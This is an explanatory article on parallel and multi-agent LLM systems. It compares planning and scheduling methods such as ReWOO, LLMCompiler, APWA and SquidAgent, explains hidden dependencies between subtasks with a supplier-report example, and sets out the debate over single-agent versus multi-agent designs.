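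Their aim was to save tokens. An agent that works step by step, like ReAct, sends its whole history to the model again at every step. If the instructions, examples and question take $p$ tokens and each step adds $r$ more, then over $k$ steps the model reads

$$kp + r\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens. In ReWOO, the model reads the opening prompt about twice, once to plan and once to solve, and reads each result once, which comes to roughly $2p + kr$. For eight steps with $p = 1{,}000$ and $r = 500$, that is 22,000 tokens for the step-by-step agent and 6,000 for ReWOO. In tests with GPT-3.5 on six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. The gain that Xu and colleagues report is in tokens, not in running time.

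The placeholders matter for running time because they also record dependencies. Any step that mentions #E1 depends on the step with that label, so a program can extract the dependency graph from the plan's text.

ReWOO's planner never reads a tool result, so it is easy to train separately. Xu and colleagues collected about 2,000 plans that had led GPT-3.5 to correct answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The resulting planner could match GPT-3.5. Like any fixed plan, though, ReWOO's plan can't change in response to what the tools return.

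### Starting each subtask when its inputs are ready

LLMCompiler (2023) uses the same kind of plan to save time as well. It borrows from compilers, which translate source code for a processor and look for instructions that the processor can run at the same time. A planner writes the tool calls and their dependencies, a "task fetching unit" that doesn't need a language model sends out each call when its inputs are ready, and an executor runs the calls in parallel.

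For the supplier report, the scheduler would start the three searches at once. After 2 minutes it has three sets of documents, puts them into the three extraction requests and sends the requests. It starts the comparison at 5 minutes and the report at 9 minutes, and the report is ready at 14 minutes.

LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct, up to 6.7 times as cheap, and up to about 9% more accurate. These are its best results across benchmarks with different patterns of tool calls, so they suggest what is possible with a favourable dependency graph rather than what to expect from a typical task.

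Many systems use a simpler schedule that works in waves. They start all the ready subtasks, wait for all of them to finish, and then start the next set, as Anthropic's research system did. For the supplier report, both schedules take 14 minutes because the lanes are identical. Suppose the search for supplier A takes 6 minutes because a website is slow, and extracting from supplier C's long contract also takes 6 minutes. In waves, the searches take 6 minutes and the extractions another 6, so the report is ready after 21 minutes. If each extraction starts as soon as its own search finishes, the slowest lane takes 9 minutes and the report is ready after 18 minutes.

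### Planning for thousands of workers

A planner that writes out every subtask can't easily handle a request for figures from 2,500 documents. *APWA* (Rose, Laws and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for jobs of this size. A manager agent writes a template, such as "extract the unit price from this document", and points to a table with one row per document. The program then expands the template into one subtask per row. A placeholder in APWA can stand for a row of data that already exists, whereas in ReWOO it stands for the result of an earlier step. The manager reads a compact description of the table instead of the table itself, because even a list of several thousand file names can overwhelm a model.

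APWA's manager plans in batches instead of writing the whole dependency graph at the start. It sends out a batch of subtasks that don't depend on one another, looks at the results, and then plans the next batch. Workers don't exchange messages, and each one sees only what the manager passes to it.

A third component, the executor, assigns workers to machines and retries a subtask a fixed number of times before reporting a failure to the manager. Retries are essential in large runs. If one subtask in a thousand meets a temporary fault such as a lost connection, a run of 2,500 subtasks has a 92% chance of at least one such fault.

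Rose and colleagues tested APWA by asking for summaries of three literary works at several levels, from single scenes or chapters up to the whole text. The input grew from 166 kilobytes for *Romeo and Juliet* to 10.5 megabytes for Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire, about 63 times as much text. The running time only doubled, from 157 to 329 seconds, because the system ran more than 2,500 agents at once. (The summaries of Gibbon also matched the reference summaries less closely.)

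The other systems in the test mostly failed on the large input. Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code, tried to page through the full list of documents and used over 6.5 million tokens before it hit a 30-minute limit. But on *Romeo and Juliet*, a single call to the model took 19 seconds and scored about as well as APWA, which took eight times as long. When a job fits in one context window, planning, handing out and collecting the work can take longer than doing it.

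### Serial time and the critical path

If subtask $i$ takes $t_i$ minutes, a system that does one subtask at a time needs

$$T_{\text{serial}} = \sum_i t_i .$$

With enough workers and no cost for coordination, the time falls to

$$T_{\text{ideal}} = \max_{\text{paths}} \sum_{i \in \text{path}} t_i ,$$

where a path is a chain of subtasks joined by dependencies. The path with the largest sum is the critical path, and no schedule can finish sooner unless the subtasks themselves get shorter. The supplier report takes 24 minutes serially: 6 for the searches, 9 for the extractions, 4 for the comparison and 5 for the report. The critical path runs through one search, one extraction, the comparison and the report, and takes 14 minutes. The speedup is $24/14$, or about 1.7, even though three workers are busy for part of the run.

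The comparison and the report take up 9 of those 14 minutes, and extra workers can't shorten them. More suppliers would raise the speedup because they add parallel work. If the comparison took no longer with ten suppliers, the serial time would be 59 minutes and the critical path still 14, a speedup of 4.2. In practice, comparing ten suppliers would probably take longer, which would lengthen the critical path and lower the speedup.

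A limit on the number of workers also reduces the speedup. If the system can run only two at a time, the three lanes need at least 8 minutes instead of 5, and the report is ready after 17 minutes. Such a limit may explain another result from Rose and colleagues, who had web-browsing agents write reports on lists of topics. The run took 143 seconds for 10 topics and 157 for 20, as expected if the topics were independent, but 595 for 100.

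The time saved on a real task is hard to predict from the graph alone. Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026), in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, added parallel scheduling to Magentic-One and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that require web searches, files and code. On tasks of medium difficulty, scheduling shortened the longest chain of dependent steps from 5.7 to 3.3 on average. If all steps took equally long, the system would run 1.7 times as fast, but in a test with one attempt at each task, the running time fell only from 164 to 154 seconds. Steps differ in length, so removing short ones from that chain saves little time. With a different model on GAIA2-mini, a set of tasks in a more changeable environment, the same change cut the time from 681 to 244 seconds.

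### What splitting the work costs

The formula for $T_{\text{ideal}}$ assumes that three workers can do the extractions as easily as one agent doing them in a row. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of overhead that break this assumption. One is the re-exploration cost. For example, the orchestrator may have worked out from the manager's request that prices should exclude tax and that delivery times should be in working days. Each new worker has to work this out again, whereas a single agent does so only once.

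The other is the alignment cost, which arises when workers' outputs don't fit together. If one extraction gives the price per box in euros and another gives the price per unit in dollars, someone has to reconcile them before the comparison can start. A single agent would probably choose a format for supplier A and keep it for B and C. These choices link subtasks that look independent in the graph because planners tend to record only explicit dependencies.

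LLMCompiler and similar systems run subtasks in parallel whenever the graph allows it. Lin and colleagues propose a test for each layer of the graph, where a layer is a set of subtasks whose dependencies all lie in earlier layers. For a layer $L$, the system should run the subtasks in parallel only if

$$\sum_{i \in L} t_i \;>\; \max_{i \in L} t_i + C_{\text{explore}} + C_{\text{align}} .$$

The left side is the time needed to do the layer serially. The right side is the time for the slowest subtask plus the two hidden overheads. Working in parallel must save more time than coordination adds.

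Suppose that the hidden costs come to 5 minutes for the searches and another 5 for the extractions:

| Layer | Serial | Parallel, no hidden costs | Parallel, with hidden costs | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three searches | 6 min | 2 min | 7 min | Serial, 6 min |
| Three extractions | 9 min | 3 min | 8 min | Parallel, 8 min |
| Comparison | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min | One subtask, 4 min |
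| Report | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | One subtask, 5 min |
| Total | 24 min | 14 min | 24 min | 23 min |

Always running in parallel now takes 24 minutes, the same as the serial plan, and uses more tokens. Parallel searches save 4 minutes of working time and parallel extractions save 6, but each parallel layer adds 5 minutes of overhead. Under the rule, only the extractions run in parallel, and the plan takes 23 minutes, just one minute less than the serial plan. To get close to 14 minutes, the system has to reduce the hidden overhead.

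### How SquidAgent applies the rule

SquidAgent tries to reduce both re-exploration and alignment overhead. When a layer runs in parallel, each worker starts from a copy of the orchestrator's session, so it already has the orchestrator's reasoning, decisions and partial plans. Lin and colleagues treat the re-exploration overhead as roughly zero after this copying. Before the workers start, the orchestrator also writes a block of shared conventions, which might fix the currency, units and column names for the extractions. This replaces much of the alignment overhead with a known amount of writing.

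The system then needs to estimate the terms of the rule before any work begins. Language models are bad at predicting how long they will take, apparently because they answer in terms of human working time, as if a coding job that takes them minutes were "a few-day task". SquidAgent therefore asks the model how many tokens each subtask will write, and how many the conventions for each layer will need. An ordinary program works out the ratio

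$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \in L} \tau_i}{\max_{i \in L} \tau_i + \hat C_{\text{align}}},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the predicted number of output tokens for subtask $i$. The layer runs in parallel only if $\hat\rho$ is above 1.9.

Lin and colleagues checked the token estimates on 59 subtasks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual output token counts was 0.77, compared with 0.16 for predicted and actual running time. The time predictions put 44% of subtask pairs in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the token predictions put 17% in the wrong order.

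Individual token estimates can still be wrong by a factor of two to five. Some of this error cancels out, since doubling every number in the ratio leaves it unchanged. The threshold of 1.9 guards against the rest. As long as the estimated ratio is within 0.9 of the true one, the system will never run a layer in parallel when serial work would be at least as fast. However, the high threshold also makes the system miss small gains. In the supplier example, the ratio for the extractions is $9/8$, or about 1.1, so SquidAgent would run them serially and take 24 minutes. For two subtasks of equal length, the ratio can't reach 2, and the system will run them in parallel only if the conventions add less than about 5% to the length of one subtask.

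Counting output tokens also works best when the agents spend most of their time writing. A search for a supplier's documents may take 2 minutes, most of it spent waiting for websites, while the model writes only a one-line query. SquidAgent would rate a layer of such searches as tiny and probably run it serially, although several searches could easily wait at the same time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses delays from tools and outside services.

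### How much faster SquidAgent was

Lin and colleagues wrote nine tasks for their main test. Six were large, including a survival game, an online shop and a set of slide decks, and three were sets of documents such as a linear algebra tutorial. All systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main comparison was with Claude Code, run without instructions on how to divide the work.

SquidAgent took 483 seconds on average and Claude Code took 1,232, a speedup of 2.6. The two produced about the same number of words, and a model that graded the results against checklists scored them about equally (98% and 97%). Two multi-agent systems finished sooner than SquidAgent, in 229 and 313 seconds, but they delivered only about a quarter as much text and code. Lin and colleagues therefore also compare words delivered per second, and SquidAgent delivered 2.2 times as many as Claude Code. On the linear algebra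 tutorial, SquidAgent was 3.6 times as fast, partly because Claude Code wrote almost 12,000 words when the task asked for at most 7,200.

A further experiment measured the rule's effect separately, on four tasks whose plans had several layers. SquidAgent delivered 43 words per second with the rule and 29 when it ran every possible layer in parallel instead. Claude Code delivered 22 on the same tasks. Removing the copied sessions lowered SquidAgent's rate to 31, and removing the shared conventions lowered it to 33. Parallel work with these aids was therefore faster than a single agent even without the rule, unlike in the supplier example. The rule made it faster still by having a layer's files written in sequence when they depended heavily on one another. One such layer was a set of four appendices to a mathematics textbook, which had to cite the exact theorem numbers used in six chapters.

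Some of this gain may not carry over to other work. Lin and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.9 after varying it on the mathematics textbook, one of the nine test tasks. The orchestrator's instructions also set token budgets, with a minimum of 2,300, for layers of appendices, indexes and summary reports, and several of the test tasks contain these layers.

The choice between parallel and serial can also change when planning is repeated. In the run that Lin and colleagues report, the ratio for the handouts that accompany the slide decks was 2.0, so the handouts ran in parallel. When they repeated the planning three times, the ratio ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, which would make the handouts serial each time. On three tasks from an earlier paper about a system called Flow, co-written by two of SquidAgent's authors, SquidAgent took 260 seconds on average and Claude Code took 386, a speedup of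 about 1.5. Those tasks were lighter and offered less to do in parallel, so 1.5 is probably a better guide for small jobs than 2.6.

### Running rival plans at once

Many tasks cannot be split among agents because every step depends on the one before. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents M1-Parallel, a system that uses parallel agents on these tasks too. It starts several independent copies of the Magentic-One agent team on the same task, each with its own plan.

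The method relies on some ways of doing a task being faster than others. One task was to find the birthplaces of US presidents and the coordinates of each place. A team could scroll through a long Wikipedia page and recall the coordinates from the model's training, or jump to the right section and search for each place. The fastest plan in this example was to take the list from a specialised website and write a short program to look up the coordinates.

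With early stopping, M1-Parallel returns the first answer that any team produces and stops the others. If team $i$ would finish after $t_i$, the user waits

$$T_{\text{early}} = \min_i t_i ,$$

and pays for the work of all the teams up to that moment. With aggregation, the system waits for several answers, and a model reads them together with the teams' transcripts and writes a final answer. The user then waits for the slowest team whose answer the system needs.

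Zhang and colleagues tested both modes on the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, with GPT-4o as the model and a single Magentic-One team as the baseline:

| Mode | Running time | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, three teams | 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast | About the same | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Early stopping, five teams | 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast | About the same | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
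| Aggregation, three teams | Usually slower | 3, 5 and 1 more at levels 1, 2 and 3 | 2.5 to 3.4 times |

GAIA groups its tasks into three levels of difficulty, with 53, 86 and 26 tasks. A gain of nine tasks out of 165 is modest for roughly three times the cost.

Taking the first answer saves time because the teams' times vary widely. On level 1 tasks, the fastest of the three teams took 125 seconds on average, the next 202 and the slowest 301. The mean is 209 seconds, so taking the first answer is about 1.7 times as fast as waiting for one team picked at random. Three teams working for 125 seconds do 375 seconds of work in total, about 1.8 times the 209 seconds of a single team, which matches the increase in cost. Going from three teams to five saves less additional time, since the fastest of five is seldom much faster than the fastest of three.

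The saving would disappear if every attempt took equally long. However, when Zhang and colleagues asked the planner for plans unlike the ones it had already written, level 1 tasks took longer, cost more and succeeded less often than when they repeated the same prompt. They suspect the planner added unnecessary steps to make the plans different.

Xu, Tian and Jiang's system runs competing attempts at a task and also runs work in parallel within each attempt. Their results with Qwen-Plus agree with those of M1-Parallel on early stopping. Running three attempts and taking the first valid answer cut the time from 230 to 136 seconds on level 1 and from 320 to 169 seconds on level 2, while accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the baseline. Asking for different strategies was slower here too, at 201 seconds on level 1 and 194 on level 2.

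## Hidden dependencies between subtasks that look independent

Every parallel plan assumes that if there is no arrow between two subtasks, neither worker needs to know what the other finds or decides. The time savings in the previous section depend on this assumption. But a model usually draws the arrows before any work begins, and it can only include the dependencies it identifies.

In the supplier report, the assumption can fail even if no worker makes a mistake. Suppose three workers extract unit prices in parallel. The workers for suppliers A and B return 12.00 and 13.10 from 2026 price lists, but A's list is in euros and B's is in dollars. The worker for C returns 11.50, from a 2024 contract in euros. Each number matches its document, but comparing them directly ranks C as the cheapest and B as the most expensive. At 1.16 dollars to the euro, B charges 11.29 euros, and if C's current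 price is 12.60 euros, the true ranking is the reverse. Checking each extraction against its source would find no error, and running a worker again would probably produce the same number.

### What the plan assumes about its workers

Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, describe the assumption as conditional independence. Let $y_i$ be the output of subtask $i$, and let $y_{\text{pa}(i)}$ be the outputs of the subtasks it depends on (its "parents" in the graph). The plan then assumes that

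$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_{\text{pa}(i)}).$$

Yao and colleagues argue that other subtasks' outputs are often useful to a worker that already has its parents' results, because a model wrote those results and they may be wrong or incomplete. In the supplier example, the instructions didn't specify euros and 2026 prices, so the choices made for supplier A matter for supplier B. If they had, the worker on B would have no use for A's result.

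Workers who can't see each other do choose independently, and this is what causes the trouble. Suppose there are $n$ workers and $c$ matters to agree on, each with two options, and each worker picks the more common option with probability $q$. All of them agree on everything with probability

$$\left(q^n + (1-q)^n\right)^c .$$

With three suppliers, two open choices (currency and year) and $q = 0.9$, the figures are compatible only 53% of the time, and with ten suppliers, 12% of the time. Workers that run on the same model probably have similar defaults, which would raise these percentages, but documents in different currencies lead them to choose differently.

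### What planners miss

Sometimes a subtask needs data from another subtask, but the graph has no arrow between them. If supplier B resells A's parts and quotes "A's list price plus 8%", the extraction for B has to wait for A's price. When agents share files, a missing arrow can cause a stale read, in which an agent acts on information that another agent has since changed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an agent that reads a configuration file and writes a program to match it while a second agent is changing the file. They argue that language models are especially prone to stale reads because a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading and acting, whereas a tool call takes milliseconds.

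In other cases, neither subtask needs the other's data, but their results have to fit together. For example, both may need to use the same currency, date format and column names. The orchestrator can still run them in parallel if it sets these conventions before either one starts.

Two subtasks may also change the same file or record. Suppose all three workers open the same empty spreadsheet, add their own figures and save it. The last one to save erases what the others wrote, a problem Yang and colleagues call a lost update. The workers can go in any order, as long as each opens the spreadsheet after the previous one has saved it.

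Giving every worker its own files prevents lost updates but not stale reads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live cluster. A faulty update had left several services running a bad version of their software, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the version before A had repaired that service. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy had the bad version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release. The agents never changed the same object, since A only repaired existing services and B only created a new one. Running them one after the other, in either order, would have given the copy the right version.

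### How much damage a missed dependency does

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of coding agents separate requests that affected the same software project. In contradictory pairs, both agents had to change the same code in ways that clashed, although a joint solution existed. In complementary pairs, the two changes had to connect. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, a structure that looks up values by name. A pair succeeded only if the combined code satisfied both requests. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8, with token costs relative to a single agent that had both requests:

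| How the work was done | Contradictory pairs: success | Cost | Complementary pairs: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two in parallel, each told about the other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two in parallel, exchanging messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two in sequence, one turn each | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |

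In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's change passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two changes passed the joint tests. Among the failed complementary pairs, 53% merged without warning, but the two halves did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. *CooperBench* (2026) documents the same pattern of clean merges hiding incompatible assumptions. It also includes a case where both agents explained their plans to each other and still failed to combine them.

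Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs of requests that interacted, so their results show how much damage a missed dependency does, but not how often a planner misses one. The requests also came from separate developers, so no orchestrator had seen both. When a single agent instead received both requests and delegated each to a subagent, Opus succeeded on 58% of contradictory pairs and 77% of complementary ones, close to what it achieved alone. Across six set-ups with weaker open models, delegating lowered success more, from 60% to 46% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.

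### Four ways of ordering the same work

In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) ran the same plans under four rules for ordering the work. One task was to remove an outdated option from Signal, a component of the web framework Django. One worker changed Signal, and then three others each updated the code that used it in a separate part of the project.

The plan missed two dependencies. Two of the three workers edited the same test file, and one worker's test setup replaced the other's. The tests still passed, but some ran with the wrong setup. The other missed dependency was on stored data that the first worker deleted but a later worker's code still read. The later worker started after the first one finished, as the plan required, but the plan recorded only the order of the tasks. The failure appeared when the full test suite ran at the end.

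| Ordering | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One subtask at a time | No errors on the Django task, but slow |
| Uncoordinated | Run as much as possible at once, even ahead of some planned dependencies | Workers read unfinished output and relied on outdated code |
| Task-ordered | Run in parallel, but follow the arrows in the plan | About 40% less time than sequential on the Django task, with overwritten edits, broken dependencies and some failed subtasks |
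| Conflict-ordered | Also order or isolate subtasks that touch the same data | Correct on the Django task, and 1.23 times as fast as sequential |

The planner produced the conflict-ordered plan after it was given the failed plan and asked to find the dependencies it had missed. The new plan took about 19% less time than sequential execution, so roughly half of the task-ordered plan's 40% saving had come from skipping necessary coordination. The 1.23 speedup also appears to exclude the failed run that revealed the problem. Including that run, which took about 0.6 of the sequential time, brings the total to about 1.4 times the sequential time, so a team doing the job only once would have finished sooner with the sequential plan.

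The results on the other three tasks, all software bugs, depended heavily on the task description. One bug report gave the cause and listed the files to fix. Even uncoordinated workers fixed that bug, because later agents repaired earlier faults, and the run was up to 2.4 times as fast as the sequential one. The other two reports gave less help with diagnosis, and every planner wrote a defective plan that no ordering of the subtasks could fix. Mraz and colleagues averaged five runs per setting, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and switched off re-planning during the runs.

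They propose that the orchestrator should record each subtask's "state footprint", meaning everything it reads and writes. If $R_i$ and $W_i$ are the sets of things that subtask $i$ reads and writes, then subtasks $i$ and $j$ conflict when

$$W_i \cap (R_j \cup W_j) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad W_j \cap (R_i \cup W_i) \neq \varnothing .$$

A schedule is safe in this sense if it puts every conflicting pair in some order. This rule would catch the shared test file, and also the deleted data if the orchestrator could see what the later worker's code reads. But it would miss the mixed currencies in the supplier report, because each of those workers reads only its own documents and writes only its own figures, so their footprints don't overlap. Footprints are also hard to know in advance, because an agent decides what to read as it works.

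### Planning when steps overlap in time

A planner that knows every dependency can still produce a bad schedule. When steps take different lengths of time, it has to track which steps are still running, what they occupy and what can be done in the meantime. Researchers call this asynchronous planning. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a simulated kitchen, where a good cook cuts the lettuce while the burger is on the grill. A ReAct agent using GPT-4o completed 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of the tasks with delays. On the tasks with delays, 53% of its failures came from breaking the rule that a kitchen station can hold only one item.

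These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) also found that newer models did very badly on Robotouille, but they traced many of the failures to errors in tracking small details of the simulator. They therefore built cleaner tests, including one with 600 dependency graphs of 5 to 100 actions, which a model rewrote as everyday tasks with durations. A plan counted as correct only if it respected every dependency and finished in the shortest possible time.

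When the models wrote the schedule themselves, accuracy fell from 96% on graphs with 5 actions to 5% on graphs with 100. When they instead translated the task into a list of durations, dependencies and capacity limits for CP-SAT, a program that computes schedules, accuracy averaged 94% across all sizes and was 83% at 100 actions. With a translation into PDDL2.1, a language for planning problems, accuracy averaged only 5%. PDDL2.1 needs several matching statements to express that one step comes before another, and the models often left some out. On average, the PDDL2.1 translations kept only about 10% of the true dependencies, compared with 99% for the CP-SAT translations.

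The models that wrote schedules directly tended to get everything right or everything wrong, so some of the decline may reflect incomplete output more than poor reasoning. The tests also used relatively small models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and the strongest models of late 2026 may handle larger graphs.

Results were similar on kitchen tasks with shared equipment and several cooks. The CP-SAT approach scored 98.8%, while the best model without a solver scored 59.3%. When the task changed partway through, the CP-SAT score fell to 46.1%, mostly because the models made mistakes when they rewrote the whole specification after each change. The score recovered to 84.5% when the models updated only the affected constraints.

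A solver therefore helps with scheduling but doesn't find missing dependencies. In these tests, the descriptions stated the dependencies and durations. Given the original supplier graph, CP-SAT would correctly schedule the three extractions in parallel, and the comparison would still mix euros with dollars. Real plans also rarely include durations, and Lin and colleagues found that models predict their own running times poorly.

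### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to run subtasks one at a time, so that each worker sees what earlier workers decided. SeqCV, proposed by Yao and colleagues, does this and gives each subtask all the verified results so far. It also checks the work every few tokens and accepts a passage only if several different language models consistently support it. Otherwise, it discards the passage and breaks the subtask into smaller ones. In the supplier report, the worker on B would see that A's price was in euros for 2026 and could convert its own figure, or at least label it.

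Yao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 30% over existing agent systems. These gains combine the effects of running subtasks in sequence, checking across models and splitting subtasks, so we can't credit all of them to the order. Models can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

The more surprising claim is that SeqCV has higher effective throughput than parallel pipelines, because it doesn't keep correcting the same misalignment. In the supplier report example, the parallel plan takes 14 minutes and the sequential plan takes 24. If the comparison reveals mismatched prices, each round of repeating the extractions and the comparison adds 7 minutes, so the parallel plan takes 21 minutes with one round and 28 with two. The sequential plan is therefore faster only if the parallel plan needs at least two rounds of correction and the checks take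 little time.

However, according to *Sherlock* (2025), verification can multiply costs by up to 28.9 on an instruction-following benchmark and 53.2 on a coding one, and it may delay later steps. Sherlock reduces the cost by checking only selected steps, and the delay by letting later steps start before a check has finished.

Running in sequence uses far fewer tokens without extra checks. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents working in turn used about as many tokens as two in parallel and succeeded far more often, but the user has to wait for both turns. The second agent also undid the first one's work in 23% of the hand-offs on contradictory pairs, and joint success was 26% in those runs, compared with 55% in the others. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because they treated the other agent's changes as failed attempts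 at their own task. Running in sequence also doesn't help if the later worker can't see the earlier decision. Task-Decoupled Planning, described in the first section, hides unrelated results from each subtask, so its worker on supplier B would still not know which currency to use.

Writing conventions down in advance keeps the work parallel and adds only a few tokens, as with the shared block that SquidAgent's orchestrator writes. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how much this helps. Two agents each wrote half the functions of a Python class, and one was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries. The combined code passed 58% of its tests on average with full documentation, which named the data structures to use, and 25% with only function names and inputs. A single agent passed 89% and 56%, respectively.

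Good documentation therefore made a large difference but left a gap of about 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because only the single agent could see the code that set up the shared data, and when every agent could see it, the gap averaged about 16 points. The opposing instructions make this a harsh test, since real workers on the same model would probably disagree less. The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also well behind current ones.

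Chacón Sartori then asked another agent to merge incompatible halves. It passed 53% of the tests, and giving it a list of the conflicts didn't improve this. With the full documentation, it passed 89%, the same as a single agent working from scratch. This may be weak evidence for splitting the work, because the agent could have used the documentation to rewrite the class.

Preventing conflicting edits requires some control over who changes what and when, which conventions don't provide. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, using a small DeepSeek model. Agents without coordination ran about 1.5 times as fast as sequential execution but succeeded in only 13% of trials. Databases traditionally solve this problem with locks, which reserve whatever a process reads or writes until it has finished. Agents read so widely that they often blocked each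 other, and locking was only 1.04 times as fast as sequential execution. Letting agents run freely and restarting one whenever a conflict appeared was 0.93 times as fast as sequential execution and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

Their own system, CoAgent, ranks the agents in advance but lets them run at the same time. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the later one, which decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected parts. In the example with the trial copy, agent B had to change a single setting. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as sequential execution, used 1.15 times as many tokens and was about 5 percentage points less reliable, because a notified agent sometimes misjudged whether the change mattered. CoAgent needs tools that declare what they read and write and that can undo their changes. Actions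 that can't be undone, such as payments and emails, have to wait until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

Coding agents can more simply work on separate copies of the project. In CAID, the system in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager draws a dependency graph of the code, hands out subtasks whose dependencies are complete and combines the workers' copies afterwards. Yang and colleagues cite its results as 63.3% with separate copies, 55.5% without them and 57.2% for a single agent. Lyu and colleagues point out that a live cluster or production database can't be copied for each agent, and that a line-by-line merge catches only changes that overlap in the text.

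For the supplier report, the simplest protection is one sentence in each worker's instructions asking for 2026 prices in euros. This wouldn't help with supplier B's price, given as "A's list price plus 8%", because a worker discovers that only when it opens the document. That worker has to be able to report that it lacks A's price, and the orchestrator has to add the missing dependency while the other extractions are already running.

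## Whether parallel agents give better results or only faster ones

Running agents in parallel can shorten the wait for a result, but companies that build agents disagree about whether it also improves the result. In June 2025, two of them published advice, a day apart, that seemed to conflict. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build multi-agent systems. Anthropic described one that beat a single agent by 90% on its own test of research questions. Later experiments have found large gains on some tasks, large losses on others, and, in many cases, small differences at several times the cost.

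### The case for a single thread

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) illustrates Cognition's argument with an orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the background to one worker and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and draws a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine the two.

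Sending the original request to both workers may not be enough. In a real product, the request has usually grown out of a long conversation and some tool calls, and any detail of these may affect how to read it. Yan therefore recommends passing on the orchestrator's full history. Even then, the workers can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may come out in different visual styles. In Yan's words, "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." The mixed currencies in the supplier report are another example of this problem. Yan's default is a single agent with one continuous history. For very long jobs, Yan adds a second model that compresses the history into its key decisions.

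Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* makes a related case for OpenHands, an open-source project for coding agents. Neubig wrote it when GPT-4o was current and was criticizing systems whose agents have fixed roles. Suppose one agent finds the cause of a bug, another fixes it and a third verifies the fix. If only the first agent has search tools, the verifier can't search the code for related faults. A single agent with all the tools and instructions doesn't have this problem. Neubig would still use several agents when one has access to privileged information or when they act for different people.

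Anthropic's 2026 advice also tends to favor simpler designs. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) states that single agents handle most company workflows effectively. A passage quoted in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, by the blogger panicdev (2026), says Anthropic had seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then get equivalent results by improving one agent's prompt. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work. In October, Anthropic advised companies to fold subagents back into the main agent, arguing that this can improve quality while cutting cost and delay if the agent loads instructions and tools only as it needs them.

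### The case for parallel workers

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its workers and succeeded, whereas the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

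Anthropic's explanation is that several agents "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent runs out of room in its context window, while each added worker has its own. But Anthropic conceded that its agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. It also conceded that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

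Agent swarms take the idea further. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as one orchestrator that creates workers during the run, chooses a role, model, tools and context for each, and runs many of them at once. The best-known demonstrations are large software projects. For example, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

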